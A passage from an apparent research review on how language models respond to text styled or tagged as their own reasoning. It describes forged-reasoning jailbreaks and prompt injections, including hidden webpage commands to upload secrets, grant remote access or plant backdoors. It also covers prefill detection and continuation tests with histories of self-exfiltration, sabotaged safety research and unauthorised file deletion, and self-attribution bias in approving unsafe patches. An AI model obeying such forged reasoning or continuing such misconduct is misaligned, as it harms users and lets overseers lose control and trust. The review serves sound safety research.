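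*Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found comparable traps in 89% of failures on a selected set of mathematics problems. Its remedy is a program that predicts where the trap begins, deletes the reasoning from there on, and lets the model continue from that point. This improved results on five mathematics and science benchmarks without retraining the model. Deleting the text removes its influence, whereas a prompt to reconsider leaves the text in the context.

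Training can also make a model better at recovering from wrong steps. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) trained a model to continue from the beginnings of failed attempts. In tests on 131 mathematics questions with 10% to 90% of a wrong attempt already in place, the training helped the model recover. Researchers have tried a similar approach with unsafe reasoning taken from another model.

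Models recover from their own mistakes much less often than from the single wrong steps that von Recum and colleagues inserted. According to *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), when reasoning models' work on the MATH-500 benchmark contained a detected failure, they still reached the right answer 40.8% of the time, compared with 17.8% for ordinary chat models. On LogiQA2, a logic benchmark that depends more on matching patterns than on step-by-step work, the chat models recovered more often than the reasoning models. A model makes its own errors mostly on problems that are hard for it, while the inserted errors were in problems it had already solved, so the low rates need not mean that a model is more likely to keep its own errors than inserted ones.

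## Outside text written in the style of the model's reasoning

In the mathematics experiments, the inserted text was always inside the model's reasoning block, where the tag marked it as the model's own regardless of its style. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) instead put the text under someone else's tag, so that only its style suggested the model had written it. If models give more weight to text that looks like their own, as the authorship explanation predicts, this text should influence them more than the same content in ordinary prose.

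The attacker writes fake reasoning that imitates the target model's style and concludes that a harmful request is acceptable, then places it in a user message or a webpage that the model reads. This is a form of prompt injection, in which text from a source with little authority influences the model as if it came from a more trusted one.

Ye and colleagues tested six OpenAI reasoning models from 2025 on the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, a standard benchmark. Plain requests and ordinary jailbreaks obtained harmful help at most 4% of the time. Adding the invented reasoning raised the success rate to over 80% on o4-mini and both sizes of GPT-OSS, and to between 17% and 52% on three sizes of GPT-5. In another test, a model with access to a computer had to summarize a webpage that hid a command to upload a file of secrets. The command alone worked 26% of the time on GPT-OSS 20B and at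 most 2% on the others. When invented reasoning accompanied the command, it worked 56% to 70% of the time, even though the user had warned the model about malicious commands in the page.

These rates alone don't favor authorship, because any paragraph arguing for compliance might have had the same effect. Two controls address that.

### Bad arguments and plain prose

In one control, Ye and colleagues replaced the plausible justifications with absurd ones, in which the request was acceptable because of the user's clothes or the time of day. The absurd versions succeeded 60% of the time and the plausible ones 63%, so the attack doesn't work by persuasion. Ye and colleagues argue that the model must have mistaken the text for its own reasoning, because it would examine an outsider's argument and reject a silly one, but it acts on its own conclusions without checking them again.

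That last step doesn't follow from this control. A model that simply continues from its context might also follow a stated verdict without weighing the reasons for it, no matter who stated it. Both versions had the same style and verdict, so the result fits the context explanation and the authorship explanation equally well.

In the other control, Ye and colleagues had a language model reword each piece of invented reasoning in more normal language while keeping its content. Average success fell from 61% to 10%, with a large drop on every model. This drop is evidence against the context explanation only if the reworded version points toward compliance as clearly as the original.

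### How a role probe works

Ye and colleagues also looked for signs of mistaken authorship inside the model. An ordinary probe trained on real conversations would be no use for this, since reasoning there always has both the reasoning tag and the reasoning style, and the probe could learn to detect either. They built one that could learn only from the tags:

1. They took 250 passages of ordinary web text for each model they studied.
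2. They made five copies of each passage and wrapped them in the tags for system instructions, user messages, reasoning, final answers and tool output.
3. They ran the model on all 1,250 sequences and recorded its internal state at every token of the passages, leaving out the tags themselves.
4. They trained a linear classifier to predict, from the state at a single token, which tags surrounded it.

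The classifier gives each role r a probability:

P(r | h) = exp(wᵣ · h + bᵣ) / Σₛ exp(wₛ · h + bₛ)

Here h is the internal state, a long list of numbers, and the classifier learns a set of weights wᵣ and an offset bᵣ for each role. The sum in the denominator runs over all the roles, so the probabilities add up to 1. Since the five copies contain the same words, the classifier can distinguish them only by the effect of the tags. Ye and colleagues also added random filler so that a token's distance from the start didn't reveal its role. They accepted a probe only if it could also identify the roles in real conversations, which were not in its training data.

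They then applied the probe to a conversation about growing tomatoes between a user and GPT-OSS 20B. The reasoning score is the probability the probe assigns to the reasoning role. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning scored 85% on average, compared with 3% for the user's messages and 5% for the final answers. Without any tags, the reasoning still scored 83%. With the whole conversation in user tags, it scored 85%, and its user score was only 2%.

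The probe had learned only the effect of tags, yet it gave the same reading when the tags were missing or wrong. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model has a single internal feature for both "tagged as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning", and that style affects this feature more than the tag does.

This evidence comes from one conversation with one model. The wider evidence is about a different confusion, between user text and tool output. In 200 conversations on each of four models, users' messages kept an average user score of 76% to 88% when the researchers tagged them as tool output. Ye and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that user text and answers were easy to separate in every model they tested, but that a clearly separable reasoning role is less common. GPT-OSS 20B is an especially good example of a model that has one.

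On the StrongREJECT attacks, the invented reasoning averaged a reasoning score of 79% on GPT-OSS 20B, higher than the 68% for the model's real reasoning. The reworded versions averaged 29%. Across 626 attempts, half of them reworded, the attack success rate rose from 9% in the group with the lowest reasoning scores to 90% in the group with the highest.

### What a high score means

The probe has to divide its probability among the roles it was trained on. A score of 83% for untagged text therefore means that the model's internal state when processing that text is more like its state for tagged reasoning than its state for the other roles. The score doesn't show that the model represents the text as something it wrote.

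A simpler possibility, the context explanation, is that the probe detects the model's prediction that terse, exploratory prose will come next. A reasoning tag makes such prose likely, even if the passage so far is an advertisement for a cooking class, and so do several sentences already written in that style. The tag and the style would therefore push the model's internal state in the same direction.

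The 79% score for the imitations fits this reading. Gemini 2.5 Pro, another company's model, wrote them, so they were off-policy text. If the probe detected authorship, it would be odd for them to score higher than GPT-OSS's own writing. Ye and colleagues suggest that the imitations are caricatures, which pack in the typical features more densely than real reasoning does. That is plausible, and if so, the score depends on the density of certain stylistic features, regardless of who wrote the text.

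#### Readable and used

Even if a probe did detect authorship, the signal it picks up might play no part in the model's decision. Mogford, a professional red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses), compared a signal that affects the decision to a lever, and one that only predicts it to a thermometer, which can show who is ill but can't cure them by being cooled.

Mogford repeated the study on GPT-OSS 20B with one consumer graphics card and 16 harmful questions, and the main results went the same way. Mogford then pushed the model's internal state along the probe's reasoning direction without changing any text. Reworded attacks pushed to a reasoning score of about 0.93 succeeded only 25% of the time, while attacks in the original style with the same score succeeded 75% of the time. The method was too weak to establish whether the score only tracks attack success or helps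 cause it, because pushing along a direction built from the difference between successful and refused attacks, which should have changed the outcome, also had little effect.

Replacing the internal state of the styled text with that of the reworded text cut success from 75% to 25%. But a random disturbance of the same size cut it just as much, so the drop can't be attributed to the role.

Two of Mogford's other findings suggest that the probe's signal accompanies successful attacks without causing them. The first is that about 95% of the internal difference between styled and reworded text lies outside the directions that the probe uses. This is weak evidence, since rewording changes many things and a small component can still be the one that matters. The second is stronger evidence, because once the style is held fixed, the reasoning score no longer predicts which attacks succeed. The rise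 from 9% to 90% may therefore mostly reflect the fact that styled attacks work and reworded ones don't.

Ye, replying as charlescye, agreed that the probe's direction is a downstream measurement, not the cause. Ye also accepted that rewording changes many things at once, which makes a hidden common cause hard to rule out, and based the causal claim mainly on a different experiment. In that experiment, the researchers kept the command hidden in the webpage the same and varied only the text around it, using 212 versions that presented the command as coming from a user, a tool, an assistant or nobody in particular. Over 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2% where the command had the lowest user scores to 70% where it had the highest. The score still predicted success after they controlled for the speaker named in the surrounding text. They estimated that a rise of 10 percentage points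 in the score multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8.

The argument resembles the instrumental variable method in economics. Researchers who can't set a cause directly vary something that shifts it, then see whether the outcome shifts. Compliance can't have caused the score, because the researchers measured the score before the model wrote anything. Ye argues that any third factor would have to vary with the real tags, respond to false claims about the speaker and influence compliance, and that anything meeting all three conditions is role perception or part of it. This is persuasive, though it defines role perception so broadly that a general sense of "this is an instruction to act on" would also qualify.

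Later steering experiments on GPT-OSS 20B support Ye on this point. Pushing the internal state of the hidden command from tool-like toward user-like raised its success rate from near zero to almost 80%. But this shows the model confusing a webpage with a user, which is different from favoring its own text. The case for self-consistency pressure rests on the reasoning experiments, where the causal evidence is weakest.

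#### Evidence from other models

*Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between detecting a role inside a model and changing the model's behavior through it. The study used small models from 2024 that don't write out a chain of thought, and compared two roles, instructions and data. A probe could tell the two apart with an AUC of at least 0.92 even when formatting gave no clue. In simple tests on Qwen2.5-7B, swapping only the part of the internal state along the role direction changed the model's choice of tool in 82% to 98% of cases when done in the later layers. In earlier layers the role was already readable, but the swap had no effect.

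The effect did not carry over to realistic attacks on agents. Editing along the same role direction left the attack success rate close to its usual 34.6%, while editing along a direction derived from successful and failed attacks of the same type lowered it to 21.2%.

The association between role scores and success extends to newer models, though role scores aren't the best predictor of success. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, adapted the probes to Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 for Operant AI, a security company. Their version measured how much injected text resembled system instructions rather than reasoning. It distinguished successful attacks from harmless text with AUCs of 0.82 and 0.80, and failed attacks from harmless text with AUCs of 0.63 and 0.76. A simpler measure, how far the model's attention moved away from the user's task, did better on successful attacks,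 with AUCs of 0.95 and 0.89.

### What else the rewording removed

The rewording instruction told the model to avoid the original's unusual syntax, repetition and terminology, which is more than a neutral change of voice. If the original repeated its verdict and the new version stated it once, the new version points less clearly toward compliance, and the context explanation predicts a weaker effect. The change in vocabulary could matter too, because OpenAI trained GPT-OSS and o4-mini to reason about its safety rules before answering. Familiar wording alone could therefore make a matching answer likely, as with the forged safety assessments that Struppek and colleagues used.

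Ye and colleagues partly addressed this by changing one feature at a time on GPT-OSS 20B.

| Change to the invented reasoning | Reasoning score (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79 | 61 |
| One typical two-word phrase replaced | 65 | 42 |
| Five typical phrases replaced | 60 | 42 |
| First-person pronouns replaced | 75 | 58 |
| Clipped syntax turned into standard prose | 42 | 26 |
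| Full rewording | 20 | 10 |

The exact size of these drops is uncertain because the success rates in the top and bottom rows equal the averages for all six models, whereas the rate for GPT-OSS 20B in the main test was above 80%.

The most telling result came from replacing a single two-word phrase. Success fell by 19 points, even though the change hardly altered the argument or how often the text stated its verdict. A model that responds to the form of the text would explain this drop much better than lost content does.

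Removing "we" from the passage made almost no difference, although to a human reader it is the clearest sign that the speaker is describing its own thinking. The model responds to something like a resemblance to its own writing habits, down to very small details, and not to a claim that the thinking is its own. For example, at the start of a passage, a common word raised the reasoning score only in the form it takes with no space before it, which is how real reasoning begins.

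This supports a modest version of the authorship explanation, in which certain habits of style give text more influence. It doesn't rule out a context explanation, in which the model continues a familiar form of text to its usual ending. Separating the two would again require changing only the label. The evidence doesn't isolate an effect of commitment, because the model never chose the position and nobody varied whether it appeared to have chosen it.

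Style also seems to matter less when the text is tagged as reasoning, since paraphrasing inside the reasoning block did little harm in the experiments by von Recum and colleagues. However, their problems gave the models no reason to resist, unlike a harmful request.

### The same words with and without reasoning tags

*I Think, Therefore I Attack* (Illendula, Livingston and colleagues, November 2026) came closer to varying the label alone. It reported tests on newer open-weight models in which a user's message contained the same short invented thoughts, either plain or between the markers that many models use for reasoning. The aim was to make the model reveal customer records that its instructions told it to protect.

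With the markers, success rose from 3.8% to 13.4% on GLM-5.3-Flash and from 9.8% to 13.5% on Qwen3.8-27B. On Qwen3.8-Flash-Next it fell from 11.8% to 10.6%, which could be due to chance. So a label can matter even when the words stay the same, as expected under the authorship explanation but not under the view that style alone determines success. But most of the gain on GLM came from texts designed to exploit the structure of the model's input, where success rose from 1.2% to 17.5%. Confusion about where one section of the input ends and another begins could explain much of that increase.

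In a second experiment, Illendula and colleagues varied whose reasoning the text resembled. An agent had to summarize a document that contained hidden text urging it either to give an outsider remote access or to plant a backdoor in a program. The table shows the success rates for remote access and then the backdoor, from 50 runs each.

| Hidden text | MiniMax-M2.5, markers (%) | MiniMax-M2.5, no markers (%) | GLM-5.2, markers (%) | GLM-5.2, no markers (%) |
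|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5's reasoning | 42 / 50 | 8 / 10 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 0 |
| GLM-5.2's reasoning | 20 / 14 | 6 / 2 | 16 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
| Instructions in a user's voice | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

MiniMax-M2.5 followed text in its own style far more often than text in GLM-5.2's style, and GLM-5.2 also followed its own style more often on one of the two tasks. This is a better comparison than rewording into plain prose, since both texts are reasoning and differ mainly in which model appears to have written them. But as Illendula and colleagues point out, each text came from what the model had written when asked to do the task, so it contained the model's own plan as well as its style. The model may have followed the text because it would have chosen that plan anyway. Pairing each model's plan with the other model's style would show which one matters.

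### Defenses

Companies that serve models over the internet generally break up or remove any real role tags that users type. Neither this filtering nor Anthropic's check on reasoning that developers send back stops text that only imitates the style of a model's reasoning, because the imitation arrives as ordinary text in a message or document. Illendula and colleagues found that their attacks sometimes worked without any markers, and they recommend screening incoming documents for text that reads like the deployed model's reasoning.

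Ye and colleagues report that by June 2026 the leading closed models mostly resisted the attack. They think these models have learned to discount text that doesn't sound like their own reasoning, rather than to read the tags correctly. Ye suspects, from evidence he calls anecdotal, that heavy training against attacks makes models rely less on all their reasoning, including the real reasoning. He thinks this would hurt safety, because a model's written reasoning would then be a weaker guide to what it was going to do. Ye and colleagues would prefer to make roles distinct inside the model, for instance by adding a signal to each token's representation that shows where the token came from. Outsiders could not forge this signal, but the model would still have to be trained to rely on it.

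*Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) describes another defense for agents, which checks possibly forged reasoning against what actually happened instead of leaving the judgment to the model. An earlier defense had stopped simple forgeries, but reworded ones still succeeded on GPT-4o 100% of the time, compared with 98% without the defense. The new check reduced the success rate to 0% on all three models tested. It suits false claims about events, such as an approval that nobody gave, but it can't test a forged opinion that a request is harmless, because there is no event to check.

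## Whether models notice and resist words they did not write

Ye and colleagues showed that a model can treat someone else's text as its own reasoning. A model could also reject text that appears under its own tag. If it recognized a prefill as someone else's words, it would have a reason to stop following them. In a June 2026 study, Wang and colleagues tested whether models do this. They use "prefill awareness" to mean a model's ability to distinguish text it produced from text that someone else inserted or edited.

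The study measured detection and resistance separately. A model detects inserted text if it says, when asked, that it did not write some of the earlier text. It resists if it returns to its usual answer despite the inserted text, whether or not it mentions anything odd. If the authorship explanation is right, detection and resistance should occur together.

### Questions about harmless preferences

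Harmful prefills are a poor way to study whether models notice and resist words they did not write, because safety training can make a model stop no matter who wrote the opening. Political opinions have a similar problem because a model may reject a statement only because it conflicts with the character its developer trained. Wang and colleagues therefore used everyday choices, such as between indie and blockbuster games.

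GPT-5 wrote 3,000 such questions, and removing duplicates left about half of them. GPT-5 then reworded each remaining question in seven ways that forced a choice. The researchers kept a question for a given model only if the model chose the same option all seven times. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, met this standard on 652 questions, and DeepSeek V3 on 346. A model that favored one option only 80% of the time would still pass about one time in five. But the filter gives each model a known usual answer, so a change from that answer can be attributed mostly to the inserted text.

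Eight models accepted prefills and had enough stable preferences: three Claude 4.5 models, two Gemini Flash models, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3. All are older than the current generation.

The researchers inserted text that favored the option the model did not prefer in one of three places:

- in the reasoning, as a few sentences that leaned toward the option and stopped mid-sentence
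- at the start of the answer, as about 25 words that committed to the option and stopped mid-sentence
- in an earlier turn, as a complete answer, after which the user asked for one final choice

In the main tests, the researchers inserted text that the tested model had written when asked to argue for an option it didn't usually choose. The style was therefore fairly close to the model's own, and the text differed mainly in the opinion it expressed. As a control, the researchers also inserted text that favored the model's usual choice.

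A weakness of the reasoning condition is that outsiders can't write into the hidden reasoning of closed models such as Opus 4.5. The researchers instead switched the real reasoning off and opened a block of reasoning in the visible answer, so the Opus 4.5 results apply only to visible text formatted as reasoning.

### Two measures that come apart

Opus 4.5 had chosen one option seven times out of seven, but when text favoring the other option was inserted into its reasoning, it resisted in only 48.6% of cases. It resisted about a third of the time when the text was in an invented earlier turn, and less than a fifth of the time when the text was at the start of its answer. As expected, the model had more room to change course when the text was in its reasoning than when it was in its answer.

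To measure detection, the researchers asked the model afterwards whether tampering had put any of the earlier text there. It had to answer at once, without reasoning. Opus 4.5 disowned opposing text in about 35% of cases when the text was in its reasoning or at the start of its answer, and in 9% when it was in an earlier turn. It never disowned an answer that it had really written. Wang and colleagues combine the two rates into a balanced accuracy:

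balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of inserted text disowned + share of genuine text accepted)

Opus 4.5 scored 67.6% on opposing text in its reasoning, compared with 50% for guessing. It raised no false alarms but missed nearly two thirds of the insertions.

A model can disown the text or accept it, and in either case it can resist the text or follow it. The table shows how often Opus 4.5 disowned the text without resisting it, or resisted it without disowning it.

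| Place of the inserted text | Disowned it but followed it (%) | Resisted it but did not disown it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 11 | 25 |
| Start of the answer | 28 | 12 |
| Earlier turn | 4 | 28 |

Subtracting these figures from the totals shows that Opus 4.5 both disowned and resisted text inserted in its reasoning in about 24% of cases, and did neither in about 40%. When the text was inserted at the start of its answer, Opus 4.5 often completed the argument and kept its conclusion, then said when asked that the words were not its own. When the text was inserted in an earlier turn, it more often dropped the planted opinion but still accepted that it had expressed it.

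Across all models, places and directions, detection and resistance were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.08). This is a correlation between averages, so the two could still be linked within individual conversations. They seem to be linked in the reasoning condition, where they coincided in 24% of cases, compared with the roughly 17% expected if they were unrelated.

But resistance may lead to detection, rather than the other way around. The researchers asked about tampering only after the model had given its final answer. By then, a model that had argued for one option and chosen the other had left a visible contradiction. When Opus 4.5 was free to explain its verdicts, it cited such a contradiction in half of the cases where it detected a false earlier turn.

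### Style affects detection and preference affects resistance

Wang and colleagues then had other models reword the inserted text while keeping its position and arguments. This changes little besides the style, so if the authorship explanation is right, models should follow the reworded text less.

On the Claude models, rewording multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7 for Opus 4.5, 5.7 for Sonnet 4.5 and 22.7 for Haiku 4.5, but it made no difference on Gemini 3 Flash. Rewording slightly increased resistance on some of the eight models and slightly decreased it on others. A simple analysis showed a modest increase for Opus 4.5, but this nearly vanished once the researchers accounted for some questions being easier to resist than others.

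The Claude models could therefore often tell that the wording was foreign, but they still followed it about as readily. This is evidence against one version of the authorship explanation, that models are more likely to follow a text written in a familiar style. It doesn't show whether the tag matters, because the text was always under the model's own tag. The tag may also explain why the attack by Ye and colleagues mostly failed after rewording, since their text appeared under a user's tag. Their text also supported requests that models usually refuse.

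Whether a model resisted inserted text depended mainly on whether the text opposed its usual choice. The odds that the model's final answer would go against the text were 6.5 times higher for Haiku 4.5, and 32.4 times higher for Opus 4.5, when the text opposed that choice than when it agreed. Part of this difference follows from how resistance is defined, because a model that always gave its usual answer would count as resisting all the opposing text and none of the agreeing text. The comparison still shows that the models don't reject inserted text just because it was inserted.

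The researchers also tried questions that Opus 4.5 had answered less consistently in the seven trials. It resisted the insertions much less on those questions, but detected them about equally often. The inserted text thus seems to compete with the answer the model would normally give, and the more settled that answer is, the more often the model resists. The context explanation accounts for this without assuming that the model judges who wrote the text.

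#### Detection depends on distance from the model's usual style

Detection fell sharply when the inserted text imitated the model more closely. Wang and colleagues gave the writer of the text five of the model's own answers to imitate. Opus 4.5 then detected 6% of the insertions in its reasoning and none in the other two places. Sonnet 4.5's detection rate for insertions in its reasoning fell from 89% to 4%. Resistance also fell, but by less.

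The researchers also tried more extreme rewrites of the text, as pirate talk, shouting in capitals, or cute internet slang. Gemma 3 27B disowned 1% of the shouted text but 96% of the slang. DeepSeek V3 disowned none of the shouted text and only 8% of the slang. A model that seems unable to detect insertions may detect them when the style differs more, although slang this extreme could also lead it to play a role.

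Opus 4.5 probably detected some of the insertions because of the test method. In the reasoning condition, it mentioned an odd structure in 97% of its explanations, mainly the visible reasoning tag, which it rarely produces for casual questions. When text was inserted in the other two places, the most common reason it gave was that the text didn't sound like its own writing.

### Asking, warning and raising the stakes

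Detection also depends on what the model is told and whether it can think before answering. The standard question in these tests explained what a prefill attack is, and Opus 4.5 did worse without that explanation. Its balanced accuracy on opposing reasoning rose to 96% when it could think before answering. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B a stronger hint, telling it that there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the start of its response and listing signs to look for. Tests like these measure how well a model can detect inserted text when it is told to look for it.

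Models seldom mention tampering unless asked about it. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues took 198 existing conversations and replaced one of the assistant's turns with text from another source. When they asked for the probability of tampering, Claude Opus 4.6 separated replaced turns from original ones with an AUC of 0.80, the best of 14 models. When they only asked the models to continue the conversation, fewer than 1% of replies from any model mentioned tampering. The original turns came from public datasets rather than the tested models, so the experiment tests whether a model notices a change of writer, not whether it recognizes its own writing.

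Opus 4.5 resisted inserted text more often when the researchers warned it in advance that someone might have inserted text under its name. Its resistance to opposing text rose by 17 to 45 percentage points, depending on where the text was inserted, and detection rose by 24 to 28 points. This is consistent with the authorship explanation, since the text had less influence once its author was in doubt. But the model may simply have followed an instruction, because the researchers also described such text as an attack and told the model not to let it steer its answers. The warning had a small drawback. After genuine earlier turns, Opus 4.5 abandoned its own answer 12% of the time, up from 1%.

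Resistance and detection diverged further when Wang and colleagues repeated the tests with 331 higher-stakes items about moral judgments and traits such as power-seeking and deceit. When Opus 4.5's reasoning contained opposing text, the model's resistance rose from 48.7% to 86.8%, while its detection accuracy fell from 67.2% to 52.7%, close to chance.

In one case, the researchers inserted an earlier turn in which the assistant called it immoral to wake a niece for school. Opus 4.5 reversed the verdict and invented a reason for a mistake it had not made, saying its first response was "overthinking it to an absurd degree". It identified the inserted text as someone else's in almost none of the 493 high-stakes continuations that resisted.

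The commitment explanation doesn't easily account for this. A model that holds to its own positions should be least likely to drop an opinion it accepts as its own, yet Opus 4.5 readily dropped such opinions when they conflicted with a firm moral view. Commitment could still have some effect when the alternative is weak, as with a choice between two kinds of game, but those tests don't distinguish it from ordinary continuation.

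### A planted concept that made a word look intended

These tests are all behavioral, so they can't show what a model checks when it disowns a word. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, intervened inside the model by planting concepts. To plant a concept, Lindsey first found the pattern of internal activity that goes with it, then added that pattern to the model's activations while the model processed some text.

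In the prefill experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word into the model's answer and then asked the model whether it had meant to say that word. The model usually said it had not. It denied this less often when Lindsey had injected a matching concept into its activations, even though the text of the conversation was the same.

The model's answer therefore depended partly on its internal state, not just on how odd the word looked. While the model processes the text before a word, its activations already contain information about what is likely to come next, and later steps can draw on those activations, so the result doesn't mean that the model keeps a record of what it wrote. The model treats a word that doesn't fit those activations as an accident, but planting the right concept makes the same word fit, and the model then accepts it.

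If that reading is correct, a model detects a prefill by comparing it with what it was about to write. A prefill that is close enough should pass unnoticed, as the imitations based on Opus 4.5's genuine answers mostly did. The experiment provides a mechanism for detection, but it doesn't show that a model is less influenced by a word after disowning it.

A model's account of its own states is also weak evidence without such an intervention. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* points out that conversation alone can't distinguish real introspection from a plausible invention. Opus 4.5's explanation about the niece was probably such an invention.

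### Histories of apparent misconduct

Self-consistency pressure matters more when a model acts as an agent, using tools over many steps, because any harmful step it has taken is in its context when it chooses the next. According to Wang and colleagues, Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reported that once Opus 4 believed it had begun trying to copy itself out of Anthropic's control, it generally continued. Anthropic called this a form of "over-deference to its user", with the user being an earlier instance of the model.

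Developers can test this by giving a model a history of misconduct, presented as its own, and seeing what it does next. Wang and colleagues used 500 artificial transcripts in which an AI agent stole model parameters, sabotaged research or read data without permission. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the transcripts, and Claude Sonnet 4 checked that they looked realistic. The researchers cut each transcript shortly before a harmful step in its last quarter, let the tested model write one continuation, and had Sonnet 4 judge the continuation.

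Newer models usually stopped the misconduct. GPT-5.2 stopped in about 94% of cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 in about 92%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in about 76%, while the much older Claude 3 Haiku stopped in only about 58%. Models told the user about the earlier misconduct far less often. Opus 4.5 did so in about 48% of cases, Haiku 4.5 in 38%, and most models in fewer than 10%.

#### Why a good result is hard to read

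After each continuation, the researchers asked the model whether it had written the earlier messages. Opus 4.5 correctly said it had not in 88% of cases. This recognition undermines the test, which is meant to predict what a model would do after starting to misbehave on its own. A model that always continues its own plans but ignores plans it recognizes as someone else's would stop in this test but continue in real use, so its developer would think it safer than it is.

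The 88% figure is uncertain because the test has no genuine histories of serious misconduct for comparison, which are difficult to get from a model such as Opus 4.5. The model might disown any bad behavior, including its own.

Results on harmless work make this a real possibility. Wang and colleagues asked models who had written coding sessions, some of which were the models' own. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim a session if the work had succeeded, no matter who had done it. Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing nearly all the sessions, including most of its own successful ones. The wording of the question also changed the answers, with Opus 4.5's accuracy on these sessions ranging from 52% to 80%. In some transcripts, Opus 4.5 based its verdict on hidden formatting tags that the testing software had added by mistake.

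A model disowning a history doesn't prove that it stopped because it recognized the history as forged. The model was asked about the history after it had written its continuation, and the question raised the possibility of a prefill attack. In the high-stakes preference tests, Opus 4.5 rejected most objectionable positions without identifying them as someone else's, so it could have stopped the misconduct simply because it was bad. A good result may therefore reflect real alignment, recognition of the forgery, recognition that the scenario was a test, or some mixture of these.

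A fairer test would use histories in the tested model's own style, with the software's traces removed. The researchers could then compare histories that the model accepts as its own with those it says it did not write. If it continued the misconduct equally rarely in both groups, its good behavior would be less likely to depend on recognizing that the histories were not its own.

#### Rates from system cards

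Wang and colleagues note that Kirk and colleagues (2026) later developed a similar test of whether models would sabotage AI safety research. Anthropic reports results from this type of test in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Outside testers gave the models histories that already contained small acts undermining safety research. An early version of Mythos Preview actively continued these acts in 12% of cases and a later version in 7%, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

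When the history contained no such acts, the testers never saw Mythos Preview compromise the research. The difference suggests that misconduct in the context can lead to more misconduct. But the two tests differed in other ways, and the testers warned that models may behave well when they suspect they are being evaluated. In the continuation test, Mythos Preview mentioned that it might be under evaluation in only 2.2% of cases, but when asked directly, it distinguished similar transcripts from real use 74% of the time.

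When it continued, its actions also differed from its reasoning more often, in 65% of cases compared with 5% for Opus 4.6 and 8% for Sonnet 4.6. These percentages cover only the small share of cases in which each model continued. Anthropic said it was disappointed by the model's susceptibility to this kind of prefill, but considered the weakness fairly narrow because the model had become less likely to cooperate with prefills about weapons and similar misuse.

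Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a broader measure. An automated investigator inserted complete harmful turns in the model's voice, and a judge scored how concerning the model's later behavior was. The investigator sometimes also wrote into the model's reasoning, which Anthropic's customers cannot do. Mythos 5.1 was slightly more susceptible than Claude Opus 5 but less susceptible than Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, so newer models have not improved steadily. The card compares average scores, which can't be compared directly with the 7% and 12% for Mythos Preview.

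One of Anthropic's tests shows how much the source of a history can matter. For the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic collected real coding sessions in which either Mythos Preview or Opus 4.6 had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files. It cut each session just before that point and had both models choose the next action. Each model repeated the destructive behavior less than half the time, even though every session had originally led to it. Mythos Preview was less destructive than Opus 4.6 on both models' sessions, but the size of the difference depended heavily on which model had produced the sessions.

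## How models judge actions shown as their own

Developers often ask a model to check its own work. A coding agent may review its changes before anyone merges them, and an agent may estimate the risk of a tool call before making it. If a model judges an action more leniently because the action appears to be its own, these checks fail when the model has done something wrong.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues define self-attribution bias as a model's tendency to rate an action as more correct or less risky when the conversation presents it as the model's own than when a user presents the same action. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, published in March 2026, they tested for it in ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The newest was GPT-5, from August 2025.

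### Apparent author and true author

Khullar and colleagues varied the apparent author of an action by changing where it appeared. In the baseline, the user presented the action in a new conversation and asked the model to rate it. In the previous-turn format, the action appeared as the model's own earlier answer, and the user then asked for a rating. In the same-turn format, the model produced the action and rated it in a single response.

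The researchers separately varied who had actually produced each action. Some came from the rating model. Others came from a different model or from people, and the researchers placed these in the rating model's turn as if it had written them.

A common problem in research on whether models favor their own work is that a strong model may prefer its own code because the code is better. Khullar and colleagues avoided this by comparing two ratings of the same code, so its quality could not explain the difference between the ratings.

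Most of the tests involved software or computer use. Models wrote patches (proposed changes to a program) for real bugs and rated how likely the patches were to be correct. In a second set of tasks, the researchers planted requests for insecure changes in the program's files, disguised as comments from its maintainers. They kept only the patches in which the model had complied, then asked for a rating of the patch's security or a decision on whether to approve it. Other tests covered phishing emails and an office assistant that could leak confidential documents.

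### More lenient ratings, mostly for bad work

The software's own tests showed which bug fixes worked, so the researchers could measure how well the ratings separated working fixes from failing ones. They used the AUROC (also called the AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen working fix gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half.

When GPT-5's patches appeared in a user's message, its ratings of them had an AUROC of 0.99, meaning it rated a failing patch above a working one in about 1% of pairs. The AUROC fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format, which correspond to errors in about 8% and 11% of pairs. It fell because GPT-5 raised its ratings of failing patches more than those of working ones; an equal increase would have left the order unchanged.

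The baseline of 0.99 is surprisingly high for a model that only reads the code. In the online discussion of *Self-Attribution Bias*, one reader noticed that almost all the other models rated GPT-5's patches lower on average than those of the much weaker GPT-5-nano, and wondered whether the ratings were meaningful. The exact figures may therefore not apply to other code, but the shift between formats doesn't depend on such a high baseline.

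In one of the security tests, a model was five times as likely to approve an unsafe patch when the patch appeared to be its own. Some individual ratings reversed completely. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in the baseline, but at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

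Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned before it rated insecure code. The bias was weaker after longer reasoning in some cases, but not consistently. They suggest it was weaker in those cases because the reasoning had been removed by the time of the rating, so the remaining text looked less like something the model would have written directly.

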